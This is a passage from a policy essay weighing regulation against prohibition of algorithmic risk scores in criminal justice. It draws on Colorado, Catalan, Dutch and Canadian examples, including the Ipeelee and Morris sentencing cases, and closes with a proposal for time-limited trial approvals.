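The variety of the tools is a good reason to regulate them rather than ban them all, since regulators can allow a score for one decision and refuse it for another. The Council on Criminal Justice's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), produced by the research organisation RAND, criticises the way people discuss and govern very different tools as if they were one. A ban on all individual risk scores would have stopped the Colorado county from using a tool that may have prevented injuries to children, and would have left officials to rely on their own unaudited hunches.

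Regulation works only if someone can carry it out. Neither Catalonia's justice department nor the Dutch probation services fully understood their own software, and an impact assessment written by such an agency would be of little use. Duties are also easy to delay. The European ban took effect on schedule, but the duties for high-risk systems have been delayed by sixteen months. A ban also means the person affected does not have to prove that a particular score was wrong.

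The Ontario Bar Association makes a different argument for prohibition in its reply to the Law Commission of Ontario's issue paper, *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (2025). It says that using scores based on a discriminatory history to sentence Indigenous and Black offenders is incompatible with Canadian sentencing principles. In *Ipeelee* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to consider how colonialism, poverty and broken families may have made an Indigenous offender less blameworthy. In *Morris* (2021), Ontario's appeal court allowed judges to take account of anti-Black racism in a similar way. Unemployment, family breakdown and early arrests tend to raise an offender's risk score, so they may lead to a longer sentence when they should be reasons for a more lenient one.

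Better data would not remove this conflict, because such facts may accurately predict rearrest. A court could try to separate the two uses by letting background reduce blame and letting risk affect only the conditions of supervision. This would be a partial prohibition, barring the use of the score only in setting the length of the sentence. The association's argument gives little reason to also ban a score that helps a probation officer decide whom to offer a job or a room.

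Legislators who find the evidence too weak for either course could let agencies use a new tool only in a trial, with permission expiring on a set date unless the results justify renewing it. Agencies would then have a reason to collect evidence of the tool's effects, which current rules don't require. But the people in the trial would bear the risk of a bad tool, and that is easier to defend when the tool decides who gets a reminder or an offer of therapy than when it decides who stays in jail longer.
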